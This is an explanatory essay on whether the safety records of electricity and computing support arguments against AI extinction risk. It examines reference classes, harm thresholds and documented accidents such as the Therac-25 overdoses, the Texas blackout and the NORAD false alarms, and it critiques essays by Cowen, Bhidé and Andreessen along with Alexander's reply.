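# Appeals to the safety record of electricity and computing in arguments against AI extinction risk

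## The argument and what it has to state

An appeal to the record is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause human extinction because earlier transformative technologies did not. Electricity and computing are common examples. People mostly make the argument in reply to warnings about AI. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Some economists, investors and computer scientists found the warning implausible, partly on historical grounds.

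The economist Amar Bhidé gave a short version of that reason in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. He wrote that experts who put AI on a par with nuclear annihilation ignore how gradually technologies develop. His examples of gradual development were steam engines, airplanes, computers, mobile telephones, the internet, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines, and he grouped AI with these rather than with nuclear weapons.

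As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Earlier transformative technologies, such as electricity and computing, did not cause human extinction.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. So AI probably will not cause human extinction.

The conclusion has to include the word "probably", because it could be false even if both premises are true. Someone who has eaten forty kinds of wild mushroom without harm has some reason to expect the next kind to be harmless, but the strength of that reason depends on how closely the next kind resembles the others.

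Hardly anyone disputes that humanity survived electricity and computing. It has also survived nerve gas, nuclear weapons and every other invention, since otherwise nobody would be here to make the argument. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and computing, and critics who think AI differs from earlier technologies object to that claim. *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, a Mind Matters reply to an article on how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, calls AI "a tool like fire or electricity".

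Authors also draw conclusions of different strengths from the same history. In a Bloomberg column on the question "Will AI kill us all?", republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the printing press and electricity had their misuses too, and that it would have been a mistake to stop or even slow either one. Someone could accept this conclusion about policy and still think that AI carries a real risk of extinction. Cowen does not put the risk at zero, but he rates AI as no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war.

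"Of that kind" usually means that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electricity made electric lights, refrigerators and phones possible, whereas the zip fastener is widely used but does one job and led to few other inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a general-purpose technology, along with electricity, computers and the internet. The definition covers a technology's economic reach, not how much damage it can do.

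An argument from past cases also needs a reference class, the set of past cases compared with a new case to estimate a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with car insurance in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps everyone in the same city, and can then narrow the set to people of the same age with the same type of car. There is no rule for choosing the one correct set. In Narayanan and Kapoor's illustration, the choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

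The choice gets harder as precedents get scarcer. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but one could count the case among failed negotiations, among withdrawals from international agreements, or among forced currency conversions. For extinction through AI, they report, people have tried the extinction of animal species, global transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. (Their own view is that none of these will do.)

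A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. If 50 of a city's 1,000 drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 5% a year. The blogger Scott Alexander gives another example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, about a 2022 contest in which forecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes. He writes that centuries of records on natural plagues give a base rate of roughly 25% per century, or 20% for the years to 2100. A 25% chance of a plague in a century is a 75% chance of escaping one, which over 78 years becomes 0.75 to the power 0.78, or about 80%, leaving a 20% chance of a plague. Alexander then points out that medicine and epidemiology are better now than in most of those centuries, which is a reason to go below the base rate. Unlike plagues, human extinction caused by technology has never happened, so getting a probability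 above zero from that record requires a further assumption.

### Four arguments from the same history

The claim that electricity did not destroy us can be a step in at least four different arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

The simplest version of the argument treats the record as a base rate. Many transformative technologies have caused no extinctions, so the probability that the next one will is low. For this to work, the rule for which technologies to include must be set before looking at how they turned out, and those technologies must resemble AI in whatever respects bear on extinction. There must also be enough of them, because five technologies without an extinction would be unsurprising even if each had carried a one-in-ten risk. The choice of reference class can also change the estimate a lot. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023)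 set out what he was estimating and what he included for each class. One of his classes covers what happens to other species when a more capable one appears, and it contains many extinctions, including those of large animals soon after humans arrived.

Another argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention, is slow. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it takes "decades, not years" for general-purpose technologies. People have to change their habits and firms have to reorganise before a new tool has much effect, so there is time to notice and correct problems. This argument depends less than a base rate does on how many past technologies it cites, because a single well-understood case can show the mechanism at work.

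The argument that slow adoption gives protection depends on where the danger comes from. If AI could do catastrophic harm while a company was still building or testing it, slow adoption by everyone else would be little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor state that they see both benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment. The most dangerous uses would also have to spread slowly, because a slow average can hide one application that spreads quickly. Finally, someone would have to use the extra time to reduce the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation would be harder if adoption were so rapid that regulators could not step in until it was too late, but that they have so far seen no such case in tasks where errors have serious consequences.

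A third argument grants that earlier technologies did harm and points out that societies got the harm under control. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation. In each industry, companies competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the general claim that past transitions, from writing to the internet, were disruptive but "ultimately became governable" as norms, standards and institutions grew up around them. This argument uses past damage as evidence, so a list of electrocutions does not refute it.

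A harm that left nobody to contain it would refute the argument. Regulators learned from accidents that people survived, so the argument covers AI only if the first serious failures are small enough to recover from. People also have to be able to see the harm and trace it to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash can be traced fairly directly to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what the products have done and regulators have been slow to act. The institutions also have to work. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, claim that they no longer do, and that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently. If they are right, the older successes are a poor guide to what happens next.

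The false-alarm argument is about the people who issue warnings. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in 2023 that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet together with social media. It concludes that there is little reason to expect AI to be the exception. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collects darker predictions, including a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization.

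Here the cases are predictions, and the base rate would be the share that came true. That share bears on extinction only if the old predictions resemble the new one in what they foretold and in the grounds people had for them. In the 1890s people warned that cycling would leave riders with a disfigured "bicycle face", and the failure of that warning is little evidence about a warning of extinction. Some old fears had much better grounds. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse came straight after the First World War, when killing on a scale that nobody alive had seen led nearly every commentator in the West to worry that ever more powerful weapons would end civilization. A fair collection would also include the warnings that came true. It would have to separate the warnings that were wrong from those that failed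 because people took precautions in response, and that is hard to do in hindsight.

### Sample, threshold and statistic

Authors often switch between these arguments within a few paragraphs, and many leave out details that a reader would need to check any of them. Those details are which technologies are in the sample, how much harm counts as failure, and what, if anything, the author calculates.

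The sample is the set of technologies an author lists or counts, together with the rule for including them. In the Project Syndicate essay, Bhidé sets nuclear weapons apart from AI, while *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* places them, with the Industrial Revolution, among AI's closest parallels. Either choice might be defensible, but without the rule, readers can't tell whether a technology was left out for a reason. Some rules settle the result in advance. For example, "inventions that we now take for granted" excludes any invention that ended in disaster.

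The threshold is the amount of harm at which a technology counts as having failed. It can lie anywhere from a few deaths to the death of everyone, and moving it can reverse the verdict on the same technology:

- If a technology fails once it has killed people, electricity has failed.
- If a technology fails only once it has killed everyone, electricity has passed.

Like electricity, nuclear weapons have killed people but have not caused human extinction. To distinguish the two by their safety records, an author has to choose a threshold between those outcomes, such as the destruction of a city. An extinction threshold matches the question about AI, but no technology has ever crossed it, so the record cannot show which kinds of technology are dangerous. A lower threshold provides failures to study, but the author then has to explain how deaths on a small scale bear on the chance of extinction.

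Some authors judge past technologies by outcomes other than deaths. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, denies that humanity's end is coming, and the history he cites includes the claim that every earlier technological revolution eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. The headline of a commentary by Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, is about whether technology makes lives better or worse. A technology could do well on employment or living standards for a century and still be capable of causing a catastrophe, so readers need to know which outcome an argument is about.

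The statistic is a number that an author calculates from the sample, such as a rate or an upper bound. Many authors calculate none, and an argument can be good without one. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they have not tried to quantify probabilities and are describing the median outcome as they see it. But "probably not" is compatible with a risk of 40% and with a risk of one in a billion, and listeners fill in the number themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times smaller before using that term.

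The same essay contains an estimate of asteroid risk that answers all three questions. The sample is the thousands of small impacts that scientists have observed. The threshold is an impact that would raise enough dust to darken the skies for a long period and bring down global agriculture, and researchers work out its size from nuclear test data and some assumptions about physics. The statistic is how often an impact of that size should occur, which they estimate by extending the relationship between impact energy and frequency from small impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable relationship to extend.

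## The harm that electricity and computing have caused

Electricity and computing have both killed people, although those who appeal to their safety record treat them as technologies that turned out fine. The death toll depends on the method of counting. Officials can count some deaths individually but can only estimate others, and people disagree about whether the technology is to blame for many more.

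### Electricity

Electric shock is the easiest of these harms to count. It kills hundreds of people a year in the United States. A doctor or coroner records contact with electric current as the cause on each death certificate, and statisticians add up the certificates. The count usually leaves out people who die in house fires started by faulty wiring, because they are recorded as fire deaths.

Deaths from the loss of electricity are harder to count. In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri brought severe cold to Texas. Power stations and the gas supplies that fed them froze just as households turned up their heating, and millions of people lost power. Insurance Journal (2022) reported the state's final count of 246 deaths across 77 counties. Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died because the storm made an existing illness worse, for example by interrupting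 dialysis or oxygen treatment. Dangerous roads caused 22 deaths, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10 and falls nine.

The Texas health department (DSHS 2021) counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified its connection to the storm. Staff looked for cases from 15 February to 27 October, using death certificates, special reporting forms and informal reports that they checked. The Texas Tribune (2022) gives the official breakdown as 148 "direct" deaths, 92 "indirect" and six "possible". Under the federal criteria that Texas used, a direct death comes from the physical force of a disaster, such as the cold, and an indirect death comes from conditions the disaster creates, such as an icy road.

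The figure of 246 counts all deaths from the storm, including some that the blackout did not cause, such as some of the 22 deaths on the roads. But the storm's true toll may be much higher. In May 2021, when the official toll was 151, BuzzFeed reported that the true number was probably four or five times higher, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths. Estimates of this kind usually compare all deaths during a disaster with the number in a normal year, so they can include a person whose death certificate mentions only a heart attack. Experts told The Texas Tribune that a complete count may never be possible.

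During the Texas blackout, grid operators deliberately disconnected customers to keep demand within what the remaining power stations could supply. Without those cuts the whole grid might have shut down, and restarting a grid from a complete shutdown can take weeks. The Texas grid is largely separate from its neighbours, which kept the failure from spreading but limited how much power Texas could import.

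Air pollution from power stations kills far more people than electric shock does, and nobody can count those deaths individually, because death certificates don't list power stations as a cause. Researchers instead take the pollution that each plant emits, model how wind and chemistry carry fine particles to the places where people live, and use studies of large populations to estimate how much death rates rise with exposure. Suppose that particles from power stations raise the death rate in a region by 1%, and that 101,000 people die there in a year. Without the particles, 100,000 would have died, so the estimate is 1,000 deaths. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. Published estimates for the United States around 2000 were in the tens of thousands of deaths a year, mostly from coal. Estimates for recent years are much lower, since many coal plants have closed or installed equipment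 that cleans their smoke.

Unlike the Texas deaths, these deaths came from plants that were working as their builders intended. One could also blame them on coal instead of electricity, since hydroelectric dams generate electricity without smoke. An author who does so can report a much safer record for electricity from the same facts.

### Computing

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that people have called these the worst accidents in the 35-year history of medical accelerators. She adds that nobody officially investigated them, so information about how the manufacturer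 wrote and tested the software is incomplete.

The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area, or with X-rays, which required a much stronger beam. Patients were in danger if it fired the strong beam while the rest of the machine was set up for the weak one. In lecture slides on the case, the computer scientist Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input, which are faults where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If an operator typed and corrected the settings quickly enough, one part of the program could act on the new setting while another still used the old one.

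SmartBear's *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*, a software company's blog post, reports that a hospital physicist eventually reproduced the fault by entering data extremely fast, and measured a dose more than 100 times what he expected. The post also says that the previous model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but its hardware safety controls prevented the overdose. The Therac-25 relied on its computer alone (Hackaday, 2015), so the same fault was lethal. Leveson and Turner also blame the manufacturer for not following proper software engineering practice.

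For a long time, nobody recognised the pattern. In December 1985 a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed reddened skin in parallel stripes after treatment with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The manufacturer had already modified the machine in September, in response to an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Staff went on treating her, and Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after investigators understood the later accidents. In 1987 regulators in the United States and Canada told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine until the manufacturer made permanent changes, including safeguards that did not depend on software. The harm was also limited because there were only 11 of the machines, and each treated one patient at a time.

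Software has contributed to much larger accidents since. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading.

Unlike a fault in a single machine, a computer worm spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The Justice Department later put the combined losses of three American victims at nearly $1 billion.

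The usual estimate of the total damage from the NotPetya cyberattack is $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims reported a combined $2.3 billion or so, of which the drug company Merck reported the most, $870 million. Most of the total is therefore an estimate of other victims' losses, and it could be wrong by billions in either direction.

Money is also an incomplete measure of the damage. One victim, Heritage Valley, ran two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites in Pennsylvania. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* quotes the Justice Department as saying that Heritage Valley lost its cardiology, radiology, surgery and other systems for about a week. Prosecutors described this as a threat to public health and safety. If a patient died because of a delayed scan, tracing that death to the worm would be very hard.

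NotPetya spread mostly inside the networks it reached, so it did not affect most of the world's computers, and its victims rebuilt their systems over the following weeks. Better patching and rewards for reporting flaws have since become standard defences, as a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan describes.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The computing failures that came closest to causing a far larger catastrophe happened at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, and killed no one. NORAD's computers processed satellite and radar data and alerted other command posts if missiles were heading for North America.

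On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Other command posts received some of that data directly, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that an emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

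Accounts of that morning differ. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, states in the headline of a later collection of documents that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The group's earlier history, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), quotes Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Gates recalled being told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm. Gates's account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than the documents of the time.

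Nobody ever found the exact cause. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Further false alerts occurred in 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, traced the problem to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros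 with twos. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what NORAD was sending. The same thing happened on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

According to the senators, the officers on duty disbelieved the data because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war.

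Their report also gives some idea of how often staff had to make such judgements. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They called the next level, which brought in senior commanders, four times. (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by the congressional auditor, GAO, lists five because it includes 6 June.) Officers never called the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

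Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring because the system had caught its own error and people could overrule the computer. The National Security Archive history also gives the opposing view of Stanford professor Scott Sagan, who argued that a false alarm could have gone much worse during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, because nervous officers might have reacted differently. Brown and Sagan could both be right, since officers caught the errors each time, but in peacetime and with sensors that happened to be working.

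NORAD fixed the faults it knew about. It spent $16 million on a separate test site, changed the format of its test messages, and began showing its own staff the warnings it sent out. These measures would not necessarily prevent a different fault, and Brown warned Carter in June 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given about four years after the false alerts, reported that false events were still occurring.

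These false warnings add nothing to a tally of deaths, but they can still inform an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. How they should change that estimate depends on what the person believed before. Someone who assumed that warning computers never made such mistakes should become more worried, while someone who assumed that a false warning would probably lead to a launch should become less worried.

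### Harm that a technology makes possible

The total harm is far larger if it includes harm that people did with the help of a technology. In an Astral Codex Ten post about AI, Alexander points out that electricity probably helps to power the Chinese surveillance state, from its cameras to the fences around its camps. He argues that any general-purpose technology makes many activities more efficient, including evil ones.

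Electricity and computing have caused the most harm through war. Electricity powers every modern army. During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used enormous amounts of it to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Early computers also helped design nuclear weapons. The first major job of ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, was to do calculations for the hydrogen bomb.

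One way to assign responsibility is to ask whether the deaths would have happened without the technology. That test makes electricity partly responsible for most deaths in modern war, but it is too broad to be informative about electricity in particular. A narrower rule counts only malfunctions and physical effects, such as shocks, smoke and radiation overdoses. This rule excludes Hiroshima and arguably also NotPetya, since the worm did what its makers built it to do, even though such an attack would be impossible without computers.

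The narrow rule is reasonable for some purposes, such as deciding how to wire a house, but it doesn't suit many warnings about AI. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon is worried about enabled harm, and a record that counts only malfunctions does not address that concern.

Electricity and computing have almost certainly saved far more lives than shocks, blackouts and software faults have taken. Electricity pumps clean water, keeps vaccines cold and runs the dialysis machines that some patients in Texas could not use when the power failed. Computers plan radiation treatment and run the hospital systems that NotPetya shut down. Nobody can calculate the exact number of lives saved, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without these technologies. The harm and the benefit are also closely connected, as the Texas deaths show, because losing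 power is deadly only to people whose lives have come to depend on it.

Most of these saved lives are benefits that electricity enabled but did not directly cause. Electricity powers the dialysis machine that cleans a patient's blood, just as it powers a radar or a weapons factory. An author who counts the patient's survival among electricity's benefits but leaves the war out of its harms is applying a different rule to each.

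### Where "harmless" is true

Whether electricity and computing count as harmless depends on the threshold for deaths as well as on the rule for enabled harm. "Mass casualties" has no standard size, but 100 deaths from one event is a reasonable minimum. The Texas blackout very probably exceeded it. The official count includes 224 deaths besides the road deaths, and the blackout would meet the minimum if the power cuts caused 100 of them.

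A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so even blaming the whole war on electricity would leave the toll well short of a tenth. Nuclear weapons have not killed a tenth of humanity either.

| Threshold | Electricity, direct harm | Computing, direct harm | Either one, if enabled harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some deaths | False: electric shocks | False: Therac-25 overdoses | False |
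| Mass casualties (100 deaths in one event) | False: very probably the Texas blackout | False: the 737 MAX crashes, if the software is to blame | False: Hiroshima |
| A tenth of humanity | True | True | True |
| Extinction | True | True | True |

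## Essays by economists and investors that argue from history

Most people encounter the appeal to the safety record in short essays for a general audience, and three of these use the same history in different ways. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Bloomberg column, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Bhidé's *The Boring Truth About AI* (2024) appeared in Project Syndicate. Andreessen posted *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on the website of his investment firm, a16z. None of the three says how much harm would count against his view or makes any calculations.

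| Author | Argument | Sample | Threshold | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do; closest to the false-alarm argument | Printing press, fossil fuels, fire | None given | None given |
| Bhidé | Technologies develop gradually; a version of the diffusion argument | Steam engines, airplanes, computers, mobile telephones, the internet, antibiotics, mRNA vaccines | None given | None given |
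| Andreessen | Earlier alarms were moral panics | Electric lighting, automobiles, radio, the internet | None given | None given |

### Cowen and the printing press

Cowen begins his Marginal Revolution essay by saying that Americans of his generation have lived in a bubble "outside of history", protected by American power and spared any radical change in technology. He thinks AI will end that, and he expects great upheavals, with the good considerably outweighing the bad.

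Cowen's main precedent is the printing press. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen lists the Wars of Religion among its possible harms too. He leaves open whether the press can fairly be blamed, but writes that anyone replaying world history would still choose to have it. He therefore considers the harms a technology enables, which many authors leave out when they praise electricity. His standard is that the benefits should exceed the harms. That is sensible for printing, because humanity survives with or without the press, but extinction would leave no later benefits to weigh against the loss.

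Cowen's essay argues that nobody at the start of the printing or fossil fuel eras had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody today can see past the short term with AI either. He therefore advises against debating the details when someone forecasts a high risk of extinction. He writes that the correct response is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

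Cowen's argument resembles the false-alarm argument in that both concern predictions, but his cases are mostly changes that nobody predicted. They count against reassurance as much as against alarm. People in 1450 foresaw neither the Wars of Religion nor modern science, and the early users of coal did not expect it to warm the planet. If Cowen is right about forecasting, someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% should lower that estimate, and someone who puts it at one in a million should raise it.

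He does give a reason for discounting pessimism in particular. He argues that because destroying is easier than creating, it is easy to tell a story that ends in "boom!" and hard to describe in advance how a society will cope, so the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they get. He has a point, since in 1900 anyone could imagine a car hitting a pedestrian, but hardly anyone could have described driving tests, traffic lights and compulsory insurance. But this doesn't establish how far to discount a pessimistic estimate, and engineers also make reactors and aircraft safer by imagining failures at length.

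Cowen's advice to go ahead with AI rests on a separate argument. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long period of stability is ending with or without AI. With AI, he thinks, people at least get something in return for the upheaval, including more intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He also argues that China may build it first if America waits, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

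Cowen's argument could succeed even if the risk from AI were substantial, but only if the alternative were about as risky. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 3% without advanced AI and 10% with it. Stability ends in both cases, so its ending is no reason to prefer the 10%. Cowen would have to show that the gap is small, or that AI removes as much danger as it adds, and the history of printing has no bearing on either. Someone who accepts that advanced AI will arrive eventually can still want safety work finished first. Cowen supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

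In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner looks for a course between halting AI and simply pressing ahead, and he uses the Covid pandemic as a precedent. He writes that one camp wanted lockdowns forever and another wanted to let the virus spread, when a better plan was to speed up vaccines while people wore masks. He proposes a similar crash programme for alignment. In his precedent, unlike Cowen's, people chose which technology to speed up.

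The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted Cowen (2023) with an editor's introduction that added the car and the internet to his list and summarized his case as a claim that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". The histories of fire and printing may well support that claim, but an unstoppable technology can also be lethal, so the claim gives no reassurance about extinction.

### Alexander's reply

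Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten (MR is Marginal Revolution). He accuses Cowen of reasoning from "we have literally no idea how this could go" to "therefore, it'll be fine". He then considers three other arguments Cowen might have meant and rejects them all.

One candidate is a base rate. Things that kill humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence people should keep their estimate very low. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No such ship has ever killed anyone, and few people would find that reassuring. He then shows how easily a base rate can come out either way:

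- There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%.
- There have been about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one in the human family, and each time the earlier one disappeared, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

The count of species is doubtful because some of those ancestors probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them, but Alexander's point doesn't depend on its accuracy. He objects that choosing between the two lists requires an argument and that Cowen gives none. That objection is fair against anyone who relies on a count of inventions, but Cowen's essay contains no such count.

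Another possible version of the argument does match Cowen's statement that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". On this version, there are perhaps a hundred possible futures and extinction is one of them, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander replies that the futures on such a list are not equally likely or equally specific. Anyone with enough imagination could add more peaceful reasons for the starship's visit and push the estimated danger below 0.5%.

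This reply is strongest against Cowen, because a broad outcome can be likely even if "every specific scenario is unlikely." A 90-year-old is unlikely to die on any given date but nearly certain to die within 20 years. Extinction is also a broad outcome that could come about in many ways, each improbable, so estimating its total probability requires adding up the probabilities of all of them.

The last candidate is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid outbreak, before anyone had studied this, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. People took this as evidence that it could not.

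Alexander then asks Cowen for a number, since "distant possibility" might mean 33%, or 5 to 10%, or 1%. Alexander's own estimate is 33%. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't derive the figure in the post, so readers can't check it any more than they can check Cowen's phrase. He also says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. Like the list of a hundred futures, this rule depends on an arbitrary division of the future. If each outcome is equally likely, extinction gets a half when the only other outcome is "no extinction", but a third when the outcomes are extinction, collapse and survival.

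Alexander's label fits the passage on distant possibilities better than it fits the essay as a whole. Cowen's case for going ahead with AI depends on his claim that stability will end anyway, which Alexander does not address. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander wrote that Cowen had responded, that he had replied in turn, and that they disagreed partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's original essay.

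Others responded within days. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post from 30 March, records that the economics writer Noah Smith broadly agreed with Cowen and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed at great length. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone can be ignorant of the details and still confident of the outcome. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict a single move but can predict who will win. If AI systems become much more capable than people and pursue aims of their own, it might likewise be possible to predict the outcome without knowing the details. If AI remains a tool, as printing did, then Cowen's precedents are apt and the chess comparison is wrong.

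### Bhidé and the missing weapons

Bhidé's essay makes the most definite claim about what has protected us in the past, which is that technologies develop gradually. The classic evidence for slow adoption is the economic historian Paul David's account of how slowly factories adopted electric motors.

Bhidé excludes nuclear weapons from his list of gradual technologies and uses them as a contrast. He never states his criterion for excluding them, and several are possible.

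Speed is the one closest to his argument. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and an Italian pilot was dropping bombs on Libya in 1911. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945. But physicists had been studying radioactivity since 1896, so one could also describe the atomic bomb as the result of half a century of gradual work. The mRNA vaccines can be described either way too. Laboratories worked on the technique for decades, and then companies went from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine in about 11 months. If the vaccines count as gradual, it is not obvious why the atomic bomb doesn't.

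The rule might instead depend on who develops the technology. A single government built the first atomic bombs in secret, whereas thousands of firms and millions of customers shaped the computer and the mobile phone. AI falls somewhere between the two, since a handful of companies train the most capable models and a vast number of people build products on top of them. Whether AI belongs on Bhidé's list would then depend on whether the danger comes from the models' training or from the products built on them.

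Perhaps weapons belong in a separate category, which would explain Bhidé's list but make the result less informative. The observation that technologies other than weapons have not killed everyone doesn't account for the possibility that people will use AI as a weapon. Armies used nearly everything else Bhidé lists, and an airplane carried the bomb to Hiroshima.

Nuclear weapons have not caused an extinction, so the list would still show zero extinctions if it included them. Yet Bhidé treats them as an obviously frightening comparison, and almost everyone would agree with him. That fear must come from knowing what the weapons do, how many there are, and how people might come to launch them, as NORAD's false warnings illustrate. People who worry about AI ask others to judge it in the same way. Bhidé could fairly answer that accounts of how AI would cause extinction are far more speculative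 than the physics of a warhead, but that answer concerns evidence about AI, and steam engines have no bearing on it.

### Andreessen's argument and his interest

Andreessen's a16z essay mentions electricity several times, but never as proof that AI is safe. Near the beginning, he says AI is at least as important as electricity and microchips, and probably more so. He then lists electric lighting among the technologies that caused a moral panic. In a later passage on inequality, he cites electricity, along with radio and mobile phones, as a product that reached nearly everyone because sellers wanted the largest possible market.

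Andreessen bases his argument about extinction on the nature of AI. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals want things because evolution primed them to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This argument relies on history only in assuming that AI is a computer program like any other. If AI goes beyond electricity and microchips, as Andreessen also believes, their safety record is weaker evidence that AI is safe.

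A machine can kill people without wanting anything. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients because its software did something its makers had not intended. Many people who warn about extinction likewise describe a system that pursues a goal its makers gave it, with consequences they did not foresee. Whether that could happen on a large enough scale is a hard question, but the answer depends little on whether the system is alive.

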